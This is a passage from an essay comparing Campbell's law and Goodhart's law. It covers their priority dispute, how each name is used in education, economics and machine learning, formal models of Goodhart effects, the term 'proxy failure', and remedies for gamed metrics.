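Each law is therefore broader in one respect. Campbell's law predicts more kinds of harm, because it includes damage to the activity being measured, while Goodhart's law covers more kinds of system, including some with no people in them. Campbell's law would have been less help to the Bank of England in 1971, but it is usually the more informative of the two for a school board or a police department. A school board needs to know whether the teaching will suffer as well as whether the scores will be misleading.

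### Can Campbell's law be both first and broader?

The claim that Campbell was first is in tension with the claim that his law is broader. He can have priority only if he and Goodhart stated the same idea, but if the laws are identical, neither is broader. If they are entirely different, Goodhart was the first to state his own.

Rodamar's reported views don't resolve this difficulty. Ashton uses the joint name "Campbell-Goodhart's law" because the two laws appeared at about the same time, and cites Rodamar's note as favoring the joint name. A joint name makes most sense if the laws are very similar, and similarity supports the claim of priority more than the claim of breadth.

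Campbell's supporters can reasonably reply that the first half of his law, indicator corruption, contains the idea he shares with Goodhart, while the second half, process corruption, adds to it. Campbell could then have been first with the shared idea and also have gone further than Goodhart. The dates are consistent with this reply, because he had described the first half by 1969.

However, the reply works only where the two laws overlap. The first half of Campbell's law, as he worded it, doesn't cover a money-demand equation that fails after a banking reform, or a barometer that stops predicting the weather because someone has pressed a button. Campbell can claim priority for the idea that official use makes a social indicator less reliable, but not for everything covered by Goodhart's more general sentence.

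## How the two names are used in debates about metrics

Rodamar's note has had a small influence, mostly on people who write about metrics and AI. Several of them now credit Campbell with the earlier discovery, but none has switched to using Campbell's name alone.

### Who took up Rodamar's argument

Much of this influence comes through David Manheim. In the footnote where Manheim and Garrabrant write that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", their source is Rodamar, whom they list as working at the US Department of Education. Manheim's own paper on designing better metrics exists in three versions, and its wording changed:

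| Version | Credit in the abstract | Credit in the body | Date given for Rodamar's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Campbell and Goodhart, independently | Campbell "seems to have discovered the concept first" | 2017 |
| January 2020 | Independently, "first Campbell, then Goodhart" | The same | 2017 |
| October 2023 | None | The same | 2018 |

Manheim had already put Campbell first in the body of the 2018 version, so the change to the abstract may not reflect a change of mind. The 2017 date for Rodamar's note is probably a slip or the date of a draft. No publication of the note from that year seems to be on record, and Manheim cites it in the 2023 version as published in *Significance* in 2018.

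All three versions repeat Rodamar's claim that Campbell's discovery came first, but the only support they give in the body is a citation of Rodamar. The dates in their reference lists, 1979 for Campbell and 1975 for Goodhart, suggest the opposite order.

Wikipedia also repeats the claim. Braganza says more cautiously that Goodhart's precedence "is disputed". Other writers still give the older history. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) defines Goodhart's law in Strathern's wording and adds that the principle was "first introduced in the context of economics". That is right for Goodhart's 1975 sentence but doubtful for the idea in Strathern's version, since Campbell had warned in 1969 about indicators becoming goals.

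### Which field uses which name

Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies how measures fail, says in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that Goodhart studied the problem in macroeconomic indicators, while Campbell's law described it in education and other social fields. In the 2022 paper, Braganza credits Campbell with pioneering the study of how high-stakes tests corrupt education, and notes that recent writers on academic publishing, AI and ecology have used Goodhart's name.

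The reference list of an earlier version, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018), fits this pattern. Nichols and Berliner's 2005 report on school testing uses Campbell's vocabulary in its title, *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators*. The list also includes *Measuring Up*, Daniel Koretz's 2008 book on educational testing, and an article about what Campbell's law implies for health care. By contrast, a study of academic publishing has "Goodhart's Law in Action" in its title. These few titles are weak evidence about whole fields, but the history makes the pattern plausible. Program evaluators could read Campbell's paper in one of their own journals, *Evaluation and Program Planning*, which reprinted it in 1979. Researchers who study universities could find Goodhart's name in Strathern's writing on university audits.

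Writers do not always follow this division, however. *Don't follow the leader*, a 2019 paper on rankings, uses Goodhart's name for teaching to the test, which was Campbell's own example. It also applies the name to British surgeons who reportedly avoided the most complex operations after league tables made their success rates public. Campbell's name would fit that case better, because the published rates could be accurate while patients who need difficult surgery are harmed.

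### Formal papers and current usage

Machine learning researchers have a practical reason to define the law exactly, because they train systems to maximize a measurable stand-in for what they want. They usually start from Strathern's wording and call it Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also cite Campbell, and say that people often regard Goodhart's law as a variant of Campbell's.

A follow-up paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), traces the idea from Goodhart through Hoskin to Strathern and no longer cites Campbell. El-Mhamdi worked on both papers, so the omission was not due to ignorance of Campbell. For Goodhart, the follow-up cites "Monetary Relationships", the wrong one of the two Sydney papers.

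In their model, the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus a discrepancy. They keep only the cases where *M* exceeds a threshold, raise the threshold, and track two things among the cases that remain: the correlation between *M* and *G*, and the average of *G*. There are four possible results:

- **No Goodhart:** The correlation stays positive and the average of *G* rises to its maximum.
- **Benign:** The correlation falls to zero, but the average of *G* still rises to its maximum.
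- **Weak:** The average of *G* stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** The average of *G* falls to its minimum.

The benign result occurs, for example, when the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy. At very high thresholds, the goal then averages about 80% of the threshold, so selecting by the measure keeps finding better cases as the threshold rises. But the selected cases have nearly the same measured score, and the small differences between them reveal almost nothing about the goal. Strathern's sentence is therefore true in a narrow sense, even though using the measure as a target did no harm.

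For the strong result, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the largest discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is smallest. Similarly, if the schools that taught least had the most inflated scores, choosing schools with very high scores would mostly select bad ones.

Leaving Campbell out is defensible because, as Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge, their model contains no adversaries. But anyone who learned about the problem only from papers like theirs could miss Campbell's warning about damage to the work being measured.

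*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (January 2026) uses both names. It credits Goodhart with the point about measures and targets, and describes Campbell's law as "a related effect in social systems under pressure". Campbell's law seems the closer match, since peer review is a social system and researchers' careers depend on it, but the discussion appears under the heading "Goodhart Drift".

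### Attempts at a single name

Some writers use both names instead of choosing one, though the order varies. Ashton wrote both "Campbell-Goodhart" and "Goodhart-Campbell" in the same paper, and Manheim refers to "Goodhart-Campbell dynamics". Ashton's wording of the joint law comes from Strathern, not from Campbell or Goodhart.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), by Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Braganza, proposes the name "proxy failure", which credits nobody. It treats both laws as cases of this failure, which can affect animals and machines as well as people. In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza explains that relying on a proxy creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal, though other forces may limit this. For instance, a company whose internal performance measures lead it to make unusable products will lose its customers.

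One of Braganza's examples is a version of the cobra story from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid for each rat tail, and people released tailless rats to breed or set up rat farms. Another is the peacock's tail. Peahens may originally have preferred large tails because they indicated a healthy male. The preference then favored ever larger tails, inflating the signal without any cheating, until the harm to the males outweighed the advantage in mating.

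The new term covers cases with and without cheating, and it avoids the dispute over priority. It is less clear whether the term describes a single mechanism. Braganza considers the main findings solid, but says the next step is to see whether the mathematical models from different fields can be unified. The term also refers only to the failure of the measure, not to damage such as Hanoi's extra rats.

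### Whether the name changes the advice

Manheim offers one list of remedies for both laws, but an example in the 2018 version of the paper suggests that the choice of name can matter in practice. Students who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the pattern will probably disappear, as Goodhart would expect. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, they will compete for the front seats and the grades will become a worse measure of learning, as Campbell would expect.

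These failures need different remedies. The teacher who moved the weakest students needed to understand why students at the front do well. Motivated students may choose to sit there. The teacher who graded by seat could have reduced the gaming by keeping the rule secret, but secrecy would not have helped the first teacher. Manheim also suggests choosing some of the weights at random or after the work is finished. Secrecy and both of these methods make a measure harder to game, but they can seem unfair, and people tend to work out a secret rule by seeing who gets rewarded. Manheim thinks public authorities face a higher standard of fairness, so these methods are awkward for schools and police departments.

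Campbell's own remedies in the 1976 paper relied more on institutions than on the design of the measure. He wanted outside evaluators, and pointed out that one had uncovered the teaching of test answers in Texarkana. He wanted researchers to study why some indicators, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed to resist distortion. He also recommended evaluating policies rather than people. Comparing two reading programs across many schools gives each teacher less reason to inflate scores than ranking the teachers would. Manheim similarly suggests that a company could use performance figures to pair strong workers with struggling ones rather than to award bonuses.

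Campbell's remaining proposal, using several indicators together, has support from writers who use each of the names. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's rating, then science, art and physical education count for nothing, and that even a rough measure of them would help. Braganza calls combining proxies "almost always useful" but describes a "proxy treadmill", in which each new measure neglects something and so prompts another measure. In hospitals, the paperwork for these measures can take time away from treating patients. Ridgway's doubts about using several indicators still seem reasonable.

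Work under Goodhart's name has produced more exact advice about how selective to be when using a measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider measures whose errors are occasionally enormous. By their rule of thumb, if such a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing fewer than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. Choosing only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995, which few measures of teaching or research could come close to.

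Goodhart himself has also returned to the subject, in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart 2023), which models people who alter their data because a prediction rule will be used to judge them. For example, a lender might fit a rule to honest past records and then apply it to new applicants. The rule multiplies each input, such as savings, by a number called a slope and adds up the results. Applicants can inflate their inputs at a cost that rises with the square of the change.

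An applicant will inflate an input in proportion to its slope, because a steeper slope gives a bigger reward for the same change. The rule multiplies that inflation by the slope, so the prediction error is proportional to the slope squared. This justifies ridge regression, a standard method that keeps slopes small by penalizing the sum of their squares. Hennessy and Goodhart also justify lasso, a related method that penalizes the slopes' absolute size, for the limiting case where the cost of changing an input rises extremely steeply. Neither penalty is right if that cost depends on the percentage by which people change the input.

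The applicants in this model change a number because somebody will use it to judge them, which makes them more like Campbell's officials than like the British depositors of 1972. But the advice is about how the designer of a formula can make manipulation less rewarding, while Campbell was concerned with who checks the records and what happens to the work.

### Two names or one

The best argument for a single name is that researchers in different fields keep rediscovering the same problem. A school official who searches only for "Campbell's law" may miss mathematical work on selection, and a programmer who searches only for "Goodhart's law" may miss decades of research on testing. Most people who use either name also mean roughly what Strathern's sentence says, so insisting on the distinction can seem pedantic.

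The argument for keeping both names is that they direct attention to different problems. Manheim describes American insurers that may refuse to pay for treating generalized anxiety disorder but will pay if the diagnosis is panic disorder. A doctor who changes the diagnosis corrupts the record, but the patient gets care they otherwise couldn't afford. In the surgeons' case, the record may be accurate while patients are worse off. Someone who asks only whether the measure is still a good measure will worry about the changed diagnosis and overlook what happens to the surgeons' patients.

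One name for both laws is enough to introduce the general problem or search the literature, but Campbell's sentence is more useful to anyone who publishes surgical league tables.
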